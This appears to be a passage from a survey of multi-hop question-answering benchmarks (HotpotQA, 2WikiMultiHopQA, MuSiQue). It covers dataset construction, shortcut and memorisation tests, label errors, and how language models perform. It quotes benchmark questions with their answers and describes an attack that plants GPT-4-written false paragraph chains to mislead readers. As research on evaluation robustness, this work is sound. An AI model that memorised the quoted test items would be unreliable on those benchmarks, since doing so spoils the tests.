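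3. They filtered the pairs with Longformer, a pretrained model that accepts long texts. For the second question, they blanked out the bridge entity, mixed the gold paragraph with nine distractors and had two copies of the model answer. They kept the question if the average F1 was at most 0.25. They also kept it if the average was at most 0.75 and the models didn't both identify the supporting paragraph perfectly. The first question had to produce an average F1 below 0.5 when the models saw no text.
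4. They joined the surviving pairs into graphs with two to four steps and six different shapes. Some are simple chains, such as the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died. Others branch. To find when the first McDonald's opened in the country where Horndean is located, a reader has to work out the country separately from the restaurant, which the question describes only as the one that gave "McDonaldization" its name.
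5. They divided the questions so that no sub-question, answer to a sub-question or gold paragraph in the training set appears in the development or test set.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, they searched with the sub-questions, leaving out the intermediate answers, and took only paragraphs that were gold paragraphs for other single-step questions.
7. They showed crowd workers the sub-questions and asked them to write one natural question that used all of them. They chose 17 workers from 100 candidates.
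8. They gave each question an unanswerable twin, with the same wording but a text that lacks the answer to one sub-question.

Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed the third step, compared with 74.5% of the first-step questions. The other second-step questions were too easy to answer without the bridge entity, even though they came from pairs that linked correctly. This suggests that choosing facts that form a chain, as in 2WikiMultiHopQA, does little to make the chain necessary.

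The final dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, of which 16,899 have two steps, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. They reuse 21,020 distinct single-step questions.

### How far the shortcuts closed

Trivedi and colleagues compared three datasets using 20,000 training questions from each. They also had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each dataset. The table gives answer F1 scores. The human score uses the most common answer among three workers.

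| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the text but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but not the text | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gap was only about three points.

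On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that never saw the question got half the points and identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, so those paragraphs must look different from the distractors. Trivedi and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue by drawing distractors from all of Wikipedia, as in the other two datasets. A model without the question then identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4. When the distractors were supporting paragraphs from other questions, the F1 fell to 0.

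They also left out two of the construction steps, one at a time. The last column of this table is for a Longformer that reads the question and all 20 paragraphs at once.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | Text without question | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the filter in step 3 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and test sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

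Without the filter, the one-paragraph model came within 1.4 points of the model that read everything. With the filter, the gap was 10.3 points, so the filter did more than make the questions harder for every model. (The comparison isn't exact, because a language model, not crowd workers, phrased the unfiltered questions.)

The random division into training and test sets did even more damage. The builders had reused single-step questions and their paragraphs many times, so the same ones appeared in both sets. A model could then recognise a paragraph and return the answer that had gone with it in training, which is how it could score 69.5 without seeing the question. A builder who checked each question separately would miss this problem, because it comes from the overlap between the two sets.

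The DiRe score also fell, from 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 37.8 on MuSiQue, but so did the ordinary scores. Trivedi and colleagues calculated the DiRe scores with a *select-then-answer* model, which picks out a few relevant paragraphs and reads only those. With the full text, this model scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so its DiRe score is about 80% of its ordinary score on both datasets. By this measure, disconnected reasoning could explain as large a share of the model's success on MuSiQue as on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

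That comparison is somewhat unfair to MuSiQue, because longer chains inflate DiRe scores. The one-paragraph model's share of the same score did fall, from 76% to 68%. But scores on a shortcut test can be lower either because a dataset blocks shortcuts or because it is harder for every method, and most of the drop in MuSiQue's scores seems to come from the added difficulty.

### Answering in explicit steps

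MuSiQue includes the sub-questions, so Trivedi and colleagues could train *step-execution models*. In these, one network breaks the question into a graph of sub-questions. A single-hop reader answers them in order, and the system inserts each answer into the sub-questions that depend on it. They tried two kinds of single-hop reader and compared them with the same kinds of model answering the whole question directly. The F1 on answers was:

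| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue, validation | MuSiQue, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, answers directly | 72.9 | 42.3 | 40.7 |
| Reads everything, step by step | 79.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Select-then-answer, directly | 79.5 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Select-then-answer, step by step | 71.2 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

On both datasets, writing out explicit steps helped the model that reads everything. It hurt the select-then-answer model on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, it raised that model's score by 2.5 points on the validation set but lowered it by 3.3 points on the test set. The 49.8 usually cited as the best result is a validation score, and the best test score came from a model that doesn't write out steps.

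The best step-execution model scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. These scores roughly fit the p^k calculation. If we treat 57.9 as p², p is about 0.76, which predicts 44 for three steps and 34 for four. The model that reads everything and answers directly scored about 42 at every length. A model that followed the chain should do worse on longer questions, so the flat score suggests that the direct model often didn't follow it. However, longer questions also contain more clues, which could offset the extra steps.

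Part of the step-execution model's difficulty is breaking up the question. When it was given the correct sub-questions, its F1 rose by 9.4 points, to about 59. That is still 19 points below the human score, so the model also makes many mistakes when answering the sub-questions.

The filter might also have singled out questions that are hard for Longformer and similar models, which are all *transformers*, networks built around self-attention. To check, Trivedi and colleagues tested a recurrent network based on the 2018 HotpotQA baseline. It scored 64.0 on HotpotQA with the full training set, better than the original baseline, but only 13.6 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is therefore not easy for a different kind of network. This doesn't rule out a bias against Longformer, because a recurrent network without BERT-style pretraining would probably do badly on any hard dataset with 20,000 training questions.

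A better check would use an equally strong pretrained model that had no part in the filtering. The team came close to this when they built the select-then-answer model on T5, another pretrained transformer, and gained 6.1 points over Longformer. They thought T5 might be the better model, but the filter could also explain some of the gain if it removed questions that Longformer in particular could answer.

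### Unanswerable twins

*MuSiQue-Full* is the version of the dataset that includes the twins. To make a twin, Trivedi and colleagues pick one sub-question at random and build a text that doesn't contain its answer. This is more thorough than their earlier sufficiency test for HotpotQA, which removed only the paragraphs annotated as supporting. As in that test, a model gets no credit for a pair if it labels either text wrongly.

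On the test set, this scoring lowered the select-then-answer model's F1 from 52.3 to 34.8 and the one-paragraph model's from 35.7 to 2.3. The one-paragraph model is unlikely to score well because it reads a single paragraph and can't check whether the rest of the chain is present. For two-step questions, though, about half of the twins should lack the final answer, and a model could detect that without following the chain.

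One member of the team judged 50 of the texts by hand and agreed with the label on 45. Both labels in a pair have to be right, so with a 10% error rate and independent errors, about 19% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label.

Researchers still use the twins to test whether models notice missing evidence. *SELD* (2026), which studies evidence lost when a program shortens a text, adds a control to the 2,417 development pairs. Each twin removes some of the original's paragraphs and adds new ones. The control adds the same new paragraphs but removes only non-supporting ones, so researchers can separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of other changes to the text.

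### What the filter misses

Trivedi and colleagues checked the filter by running it again on the finished validation set, with models trained on the final training data. It would have kept 87.7% of the first-step questions and 79.0% of the second-step questions, so about a fifth of the second-step questions that passed the first time failed with differently trained models of the same kind. The thresholds also let through some questions that one of the two models can answer with the bridge blanked out. If the other model is completely wrong, the average F1 is 0.5, and the filter keeps the question unless both models identify the supporting paragraph perfectly.

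Current language models contain far more factual knowledge than Longformer did. Tao and colleagues gave 790 MuSiQue questions to the three 2026 models they had tested on HotpotQA. Deleting one gold paragraph turned a correct answer into a wrong one 27.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue did best on this measure, though the team deleted whole paragraphs from it and only the supporting sentences from the other two.

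But 27.4% is low for questions that are supposed to need every step. If the models failed only when the paragraph with the final answer was missing, the rate would be 50% on two-step questions, 33% on three-step questions and 25% on four-step questions. When Tao and colleagues rewrote the same 790 questions around invented names and added rival chains of facts, the rate rose to 94.4%, so the models must have been able to answer the original questions in other ways, including from memory.

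The filter also runs before the full question is written, so it tests the sub-questions, and nothing tests the wording that the model sees. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-step example. The first step finds the religion of a man called Jean Hengen, which is the Catholic Church. The second finds who wanted the Church to reform, Martin Luther. The third finds the town where Luther preached a sermon on Marian devotion a month before his death, and the fourth finds which German state that town is in.

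The crowd worker's version describes the person in the middle as a "German priest", a clue that doesn't appear in the sub-questions. A reader who knows that Luther preached the sermon can ignore Hengen. The example also shows how strange these questions can become, since hardly anyone would refer to the Catholic Church as the religious denomination of Jean Hengen. The strangeness comes mainly from joining facts because they share a name, whether or not anyone would want to know the result. Length matters less. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) reports that two-step MuSiQue questions average 13.9 tokens, fewer than HotpotQA's 15.7, although the average rises to 25.8 for four steps.

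### Errors in the labels

Each added step can introduce another error. If 5% of single-step questions have a bad label and the errors are independent, about 10% of two-step questions and 19% of four-step questions contain at least one bad label. Three audits in 2026 suggest that errors are common in MuSiQue, although the audits measure different things.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a language model to judge whether a search had found enough to answer each sub-question. When the search had found the gold paragraph, the judge still considered 18.3% of the sub-questions unanswerable. When the search had missed it, the judge considered 15.0% answerable from some other passage. So some gold paragraphs aren't enough by themselves. Others aren't necessary, which weakens any test that relies on a model failing when a gold paragraph is deleted. Some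 of the disagreement may come from the sub-questions' wording, since 2,304 of the 6,404 in the development set are in database shorthand such as "Green ≫ performer", which the researchers had to convert to ordinary questions.

Bänziger and colleagues checked whether the names at both ends of each annotated step appear in the gold paragraphs. Of 2,066 MuSiQue questions whose steps form a simple chain, 312 (15%) had at least one step that failed this check. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 95 of 6,785 did (1.4%), as expected, since its builders required the names to appear. The MuSiQue figure is probably too high because the check misses alternative names. The check also relies on a language model to extract the starting entity for some questions, and 8 of 100 extractions checked by hand were wrong.

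Tao and colleagues looked for questions that were defective as a whole. From a sample of 80, they took those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly and compared them with the reference answers by hand. They found seven with faulty questions or answers:

- "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" has the reference answer Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of his own father, and all nine models gave his name.
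- A question about which county borders Bancroft's has several correct answers, and the reference lists one.
- A question about when three Japanese car makers opened factories in the US has the reference answer 1981, and models that answer "early 1980s" are marked wrong.
- A four-step question about the Ajuran Empire, coins and the border of Thailand makes no sense as a single question.

Seven in 80 is a minimum, because the search would miss any faulty question for which most models gave the reference answer. It is well below the rates in the other two audits. If 18.3% of steps lacked the evidence they need and these gaps were independent, a third of two-step questions and more than half of four-step questions would have at least one gap. Current models answer nearly nine in ten questions correctly, which they couldn't do from the text alone with that many gaps, so many of the gaps must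 be minor, or the models fill them from memory.

### Scores since 2022

Fine-tuned readers have improved a great deal on MuSiQue. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* compares three versions of a T5 reader. One generates only the answer, another first generates the titles of the supporting paragraphs and the intermediate answers, and the third also uses a graph linking names to paragraphs.

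| Version | HotpotQA F1 | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 79.4 | 46.7 |
| Reasoning path and answer | 79.0 | 53.9 |
| Reasoning path, answer and graph | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Writing out the reasoning path raised scores by seven points on MuSiQue but did not raise them on HotpotQA, where the path consists of paragraph titles and supporting sentences. This is some of the best evidence that working through the steps helps a model on MuSiQue. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also shown that changing an intermediate answer changes the final one.

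Finding the right paragraphs is also harder on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, Groeneveld and colleagues could choose supporting sentences almost independently. For MuSiQue, *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* selects paragraphs one hop at a time and can consider more than one partial chain at once. This raised the share of questions with exactly the right set of paragraphs from 53.5% to 77.4%, and the system reached an answer F1 of 69.2 on the test set.

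Language models with no special training on the dataset now score higher still. The three that Tao and colleagues tested answered between 86.1% and 88.7% of the 790 questions correctly. This measure is more lenient than F1, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 78.0 for people. In the sample of 80, the models averaged 94.9% accuracy once the seven defective questions were removed. If they had missed all seven, those questions would account for nearly two thirds of their errors in the sample.

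## Large language models on the same tests

Most readers in the earlier experiments were trained on questions from the same dataset used to test them. Researchers usually *prompt* large language models instead, giving them the question, the paragraphs and sometimes a few worked examples. The model then answers using what it learned from a very large and general body of text.

Prompting removes some shortcuts, because a prompted model has had little chance to learn that HotpotQA always has two gold paragraphs, or that the needed sentence in 2WikiMultiHopQA is often the first in its paragraph. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B only two words, such as "when was", from each question in a two-step set, and it answered 7.4% of them exactly. Single-paragraph BERT, trained on five-word stubs of HotpotQA questions, scored 52 F1. The two results are only loosely comparable,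 but much of BERT's score on the stubs must have come from knowing what HotpotQA answers look like.

Other shortcuts still work for large language models. If the text mentions only one animal with a former name, a prompted model can pick it as easily as a fine-tuned one can. Language models can also answer from memory, which earlier question-answering models could hardly do. They may have memorized the facts, for instance that people once called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. They may also have memorized the benchmark, since HotpotQA and its successors have been online with their answers for years.

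### Asking without the text

The simplest way to measure memory is to withhold every paragraph and ask the question alone. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, did this with nine models. These are some of their exact match scores:

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 23 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 |
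| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 |

With the text, GPT-4o scored 69 on HotpotQA, so it could get well over half of that score without reading anything.

Fang and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, but there are three ways a model can answer correctly without the text. It may recall the published question and its answer, recall the separate facts and join them, which is connected reasoning on remembered facts, or guess. Guessing matters most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 31% of all answers are "yes" or "no", and it could explain much of Qwen2.5-7B's score of 24 there. MuSiQue's questions are chains of look-ups, not comparisons, so its column is probably the cleanest measure of memory.

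Large language models' ability to answer without the text is most damaging for MuSiQue, because Trivedi and colleagues filtered its sub-questions to prevent this. Their question-only model scored 4.6 F1. *Hi-Q* (2026), which describes a system that searches for evidence step by step, reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 F1 and GPT-5 scored 37.6 on a sample of MuSiQue questions without the text. GPT-5's score is not far below the 42.3 of the Longformer that Trivedi and colleagues trained on the dataset and gave all 20 paragraphs. The filter worked against the models of 2021 but is much less effective against these newer ones.

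Systems that search also draw on the model's memory. When GPT-5 rewrote the search queries in *Hi-Q*, it often added bridge entities that no search had returned. In such cases, a correct answer is weak evidence that the search found anything useful. Some newer benchmarks therefore routinely include the no-text test. *AgentHop* (2026), a set of 1,011 questions about scientific papers and their citations, runs all 19 of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a second time without tools.

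A no-text score gives the share of questions a model could answer from memory, but it doesn't show whether the model ignores the text when it has it. To test this, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, left the text unchanged, and let the models answer "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

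They attribute this to memorised answers, but models could also produce the same result by skipping conditions. Many HotpotQA questions contain redundant conditions, so a contradiction in one of them may not affect a reader who relies on the others. If the Kaiser Ventures question described the company's founder as an enemy of American shipbuilding, the company's paragraph would still name the same man. A model could return his name by ignoring the false condition, the same shortcut described earlier, without having memorised the answer. Their test with reworded but equivalent questions is no clearer. Qwen3-8B fell from 83 to 50 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80, which memorisation can't easily explain.

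### The older tests on a prompted model

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler ran three of the tests from earlier sections on Llama-2-13B, an open language model from 2023. The results are dated, but they show how a prompted model's mistakes differ from a fine-tuned model's.

Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 on the original examples and 44.2 on the DiRe probe, which deletes a gold paragraph. It kept about 64% of its score, as did the fine-tuned BERT reader that Guo and colleagues tested (47.5 of 74.2). Llama had never been trained on HotpotQA as a task, but it did about as well as the BERT reader with a paragraph missing. The comparison is rough because the two percentages were calculated differently and Llama may have answered some questions from memory.

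On the 1,000 decomposed questions of Tang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B did much better on the sub-questions (74.3 and 69.3 F1) than on the whole questions (42.7). Bhuiya and colleagues counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.5:

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whole question and both sub-questions right | 41.4% |
| Whole question right, a sub-question wrong | 10.7% |
| Whole question wrong, both sub-questions right | 25% |

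Llama-2-13B got a sub-question wrong in about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly (10.7 of 52.1 points). For the three fine-tuned readers, that share was 38% to 49%, even with lenient matching. When Llama-2-13B could answer both sub-questions, it still got the whole question wrong 38% of the time, compared with 18% for DFGN. It seems to have skipped steps less often than the fine-tuned readers but failed more often to combine steps it could do.

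Some of that failure may come from answer formatting, since a wordy answer loses F1 even when it is right. Across this paper's tests, Llama-2-13B's F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions ranges from 38.8 to 68.7, depending on the prompt and the sample.

AddDoc's fake paragraphs lowered the 2018 baseline's exact match score by more than a third, but they did not lower the F1 of three open large language models. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0. A model that looked for the sentence most like the end of the question should have been misled, because the fake paragraphs copy that sentence nearly word for word. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that these models were not relying only on word matching, and that a test designed to catch word matching would miss their weaknesses.

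### A complete false chain

AddDoc's fakes match only the last step of a question. Bhuiya and colleagues built fakes that cover both steps and lead to a wrong answer by a plausible route. One of their examples asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One gold paragraph names the arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives it 3,677 seats. The attack works on the two sub-questions:

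1. **Find what the sub-question asks for.** Grammatical rules pick out "arena". This word stays as it is.
2. **Change one detail elsewhere.** The rules look for words that modify something other than "arena" and choose "home". RoBERTa suggests replacements, and a program keeps those that fit the sentence but differ enough in meaning. "Home" becomes "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type.
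3. **Write the chain.** GPT-4 invents an answer to the altered sub-question and writes a paragraph around it, in which the Maineiacs play their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. It then writes a second paragraph that answers the next sub-question for that arena, which can hold 4,500 spectators.
4. **Put both paragraphs in the text.** They replace two of the distractors, so there are still ten paragraphs.

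Only one link in the false chain fails, and only the word "home" in the question rules it out. The models wrote out sub-questions and their answers before giving a final answer. In the variant shown in the last column, all the fakes answer the second sub-question, so they provide false alternatives for the last step but not the first.

| Model | F1, original text | F1, with false chains | Points lost, fakes for the last step only |
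|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 16.1 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 23.7 |

Four fake paragraphs lowered scores more than two did, and took GPT-3.5 from 78.5 to 43.1. GPT-4, which had written the fake paragraphs, was the least affected. On a small set of 250 examples, its score fell 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four (from 91.1 to 77.0). Taking the most common of several sampled answers helped the two Llama models only slightly.

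The last column gives the best evidence about the kind of error. All four language models lost less when the fakes matched only the last step than when they covered both. The fine-tuned Longformer lost more, as expected of a keyword matcher, because more sentences then resembled the end of the question. Three of the four language models also lost more when the two fake paragraphs shared a bridge entity than when they came from different false chains (15.2 versus 7.0 points for Llama-2-13B). GPT-3.5 had similar losses either way.

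These models therefore seem to go wrong mainly by accepting a chain without checking every detail against the question. A model that goes from the Maineiacs to the Maple Leaf Arena and from there to 4,500 has combined two facts, though they are the wrong two. This is connected reasoning by the standard that Trivedi and colleagues set, so the attack doesn't measure how often a model skips steps. The language models also still match keywords to some extent, since fakes for the last step alone lower their scores by 8 to 16 points.

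Some of the models' losses are probably due to ambiguity introduced by the fakes. Bhuiya and colleagues inspected 232 examples and discarded the 13 with contradictions. They also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose among four or five options. Their average accuracy was 70.6%, or 84.6% when their votes were combined. The paper takes this as proof that people have no difficulty, but that is too generous, particularly because nobody answered the same questions without the fakes. A careful reader might also hesitate over the Maple Leaf Arena example, since a team can play a playoff game at home.

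### Taking memory away

Schnitzler and colleagues added a step to two-step questions from existing datasets so that a remembered answer would no longer be correct. One original question asks for the date of birth of Louis XIV's father, which is 27 September 1601. The new version asks for the date three weeks later, 18 October 1601, which does not appear in any paragraph. They wrote 97 templates for such questions, which require arithmetic, common sense or manipulating letters and symbols, and people checked the 1,118 resulting questions.

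People averaged 84.3 exact match (EM) on a sample, and GPT-4's best score was 73.3. The extra step prevents a model from copying the answer or recalling the published one. A model can still recall the birthday, which leaves only the arithmetic.

Schnitzler and colleagues also asked GPT-4 five related questions for each new one, including the original two-step question and its sub-questions. It got all six right for 38.7% of the 150 examples tested. For another 28.7%, it got the two-step question right but one of its sub-questions wrong, which they call shortcut reasoning. The 38.7% is less alarming than it looks, because a model that is right 85% of the time on each question, independently, would get all six right only about 38% of the time. The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct sub-answer in different words was marked wrong and could count as shortcut reasoning.

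A more direct method is to rewrite the facts. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to replace names, noun phrases and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They translated the results into Chinese and back, had people check them, and then generated two-, three- and four-step questions about each new passage. GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on the two-step questions about the rewritten passages. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 72.2 and 59.4.

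Those gaps reflect memory as well as every other difference between questions written by crowd workers and those written by a language model. Wu and colleagues also report a better-matched comparison, which applies the same procedure to passages from HotpotQA. GPT-4 fell from 71.4 to 65.6 after the replacements and to 63.5 after the translation, a total drop of about 8 points, or half the headline gap.

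CofCA also repeats the sub-question test, using text that no model can have seen. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the whole questions correctly, but got a sub-question wrong in 18% of those cases. That share was 16% for o1-preview and 57% for GPT-3.5. The paper reports that only 36.3% of GPT-4's reasoning chains are correct, but this figure counts every wrongly answered question as an incorrect chain, so it is a poor measure of shortcuts.

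The same data allow the calculation made earlier for DFGN:

| Model | First sub-question right, if whole right | First sub-question right, if whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN, on HotpotQA | 56% | 52% |
| GPT-4, on CofCA | 86% | 68% |
| o1-preview, on CofCA | 89% | 55% |

The gap for o1-preview is about 35 points, as one would expect if the model needed the first answer to get the second. The datasets differ, and easy passages raise both scores, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the model usually went straight to the last step.

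*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) more cleanly removed the help that models get from memorized facts. The researchers generated two versions of a collection of 6,290 documents, with the same sentences and the same links between facts. One version uses real names and the other uses invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They asked six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the same 1,200 questions about each version. Each question takes two to four steps to answer.

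Without any text, the models scored about 20 F1 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones, so the renaming kept them from answering from memory. When the models received ten passages that included all the needed ones, the gap disappeared, and some did slightly better with invented names. The gap returned when they had to search for the passages themselves. A single search made GPT-5-mini's gap 4.0 points wider than it was without text, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the search, which found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented.

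This result limits how much of a high score on HotpotQA can be attributed to memory when the model has all the text. It also suggests that tests like CofCA overstate memory's contribution. When a passage about a known person has been altered, the model's memory conflicts with the text, which can't happen with an invented world, and some of the lost points reflect that conflict. Fang and colleagues chose, from several rewritings of each passage, the one that conflicted most with what the model expected. DeepSeek-V3 lost 30% on HotpotQA with these rewritten passages, and the models lost less when the new answers were picked at random.

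This fits Tao and colleagues' deletion test, in which invented names and rival chains nearly always stopped models from answering MuSiQue questions when a gold paragraph was missing. Memory mostly helps a model when some of the evidence is missing, as it is in the DiRe probe.

### Extra steps and missing steps

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make a different mixture of mistakes. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, read such working by hand. They gave 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A quarter of the 1,440 responses had to go because the text didn't contain the answer. They counted a step each time a model turned to a new document and compared the number with what the question required. This is how their seven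 categories would apply to the bonobo question:

| Category | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Right number of steps, all correct | Reserve, then bonobo, then "pygmy chimpanzee" |
| Right number, some wrong | Takes the wrong animal from a distractor and looks that up |
| Too few, those taken correct | Goes straight to the paragraph on the bonobo |
| Too few, some wrong | Answers from one wrong paragraph |
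| Extra steps at the end | Finds the name, then goes on to other reserves |
| Extra steps earlier on | Works through the Louisiana refuge before reaching the bonobo |
| Question misread | Looks for a former name of the reserve |

Extra steps were the most common fault for every model and dataset, ahead of the shortcut in the third row, which this literature first studied. They were especially common on HotpotQA, where distractors led the models to keep reading. Most models took exactly the right steps on about 80% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the larger models did so on 45% to 65% of questions in MuSiQue. Most correct answers came from correct reasoning chains, but DeepSeek-R1 often answered MuSiQue questions correctly with flawed reasoning.

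An extra step may not be a fault. A careful reader has to check the other paragraphs to be sure that only one animal fits, but Yadav and colleagues count that as a deviation from the ideal route. Their categories are better for judging efficiency than for judging whether a model combined the facts.

*Omanic* locates the steps where models make errors. Its test set, OmanicBench, has 967 multiple-choice questions with no passages, so the models have to supply the facts themselves. Each question has four steps, including at least one calculation. One question requires identifying the author of the play *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), the number of committees of three that can be formed from seven people (35), and the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

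The team tested models with and without written working. These scores are for written working, with each sub-question including the correct answers to the steps before it:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four multiplied | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 66% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 67% | 73.1% |
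| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 65% | 72.6% |

If a model went through all four steps and guessed among the four options whenever it went wrong, it would score 74% to 75%. The actual scores lie between that and the plain product, so they are consistent with the models following the chain, but also with a shortcut. In the example, all four options are Irish parties, so a model doesn't need to identify Shaw or his nationality. A model that did only the last two steps would score between 72% and 75%. The options make such shortcuts possible, as WikiHop's candidate lists do. Without the options, GPT-5.4 got 27.1% of the answers exactly right and scored 43.6 F1, though part of that drop must come from differences in wording.

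*Omanic* also sorts questions by how many of the four sub-questions a model gets wrong when asked them separately. When models got none wrong, they answered about 60% of the full questions correctly without writing out their reasoning, and writing it out added 22 percentage points. When they got three wrong, writing it out added nothing. Even when models could answer every sub-question and wrote out their reasoning, they failed on nearly one full question in five. Llama-2-13B showed the same problem to a greater degree in 2024.

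Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested something narrower, which is whether a model can lay out the steps and say which depends on which. They used all 2,417 development questions from MuSiQue and 498 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with nine models and three levels of help:

- The model gets the correct sub-questions and their answers and only has to draw the links between them.
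- It gets the sub-questions and the paragraphs, and has to find the answers, the evidence and the links.
- It gets only the original question and the paragraphs.

For MuSiQue, the table gives the F1 for links at the first level and the share of annotated steps and links that the model recovered at the last level.

| Model | Links, with everything else given | Steps, from the question alone | Links, from the question alone |
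|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 80.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4 | 96.0% | 89.0% |

Llama-3.1-70B's typical mistake was a *shortcut edge*, a link that goes straight to the final answer and skips an intermediate step. This was its main error in 19.2% of questions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5 and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As chains grew from two steps to four, the share of links Llama recovered fell from 78% to 34%, while Claude's fell from 92% to 81%.

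Strong models thus plan to find the animal before looking up its former name, but they do worse at answering the individual steps. At the middle level, GPT-5 got 98% of the links right but scored only 46.8 F1 on the answers to the sub-questions, below Llama-3.1-70B's 62.5. Some of that low score must come from how the answers were worded, because the 2026 models in Tao and colleagues' study answered nearly nine in ten whole MuSiQue questions correctly under a more lenient measure. Liu and colleagues note that they evaluate the plan a model writes, not the process behind it.

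Large language models still have difficulty with chains of program calls. *VAKRA* (2026) tests them on chains in which the output of one call determines the next, so a model can't skip to the end by matching words. As the chains grew longer, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy.

### Whether the written steps carry the answer

All of this evidence about steps comes from what a model writes or from separate questions. A model could write "the reserve protects the bonobo", then "people formerly called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee", even if it had found the final name by looking for the only animal in the text or had remembered it. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu and colleagues had agents follow links from page to page and checked their written reasoning for names that no page had yet shown them. When the pages used real names, 35% of GPT-5-mini's steps contained at least one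 such name, even when the model could read the pages in full.

The usual test of written reasoning is to alter a step and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, for example after "bonobo" is replaced with "okapi", this suggests that the answer depends on the step, but the model may be using the altered text even if it would have ignored its own. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares this test with one that leaves the words unchanged.

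They used puzzles made of facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", with two to six steps. The model wrote a numbered line for each step and then the answer. Memory can't help here. For each step they also made a second version of the puzzle with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and, by a known route, to a different final answer. They then did the following:

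1. They ran the model on the changed puzzle and saved its *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer, at the place where it wrote the changed name.
2. They ran it on the original puzzle and, where it wrote the original name, put the saved activations in place of its own at one layer.
3. They let it finish, and counted the step as carrying the answer only if the model gave the exact answer that the changed step implied.

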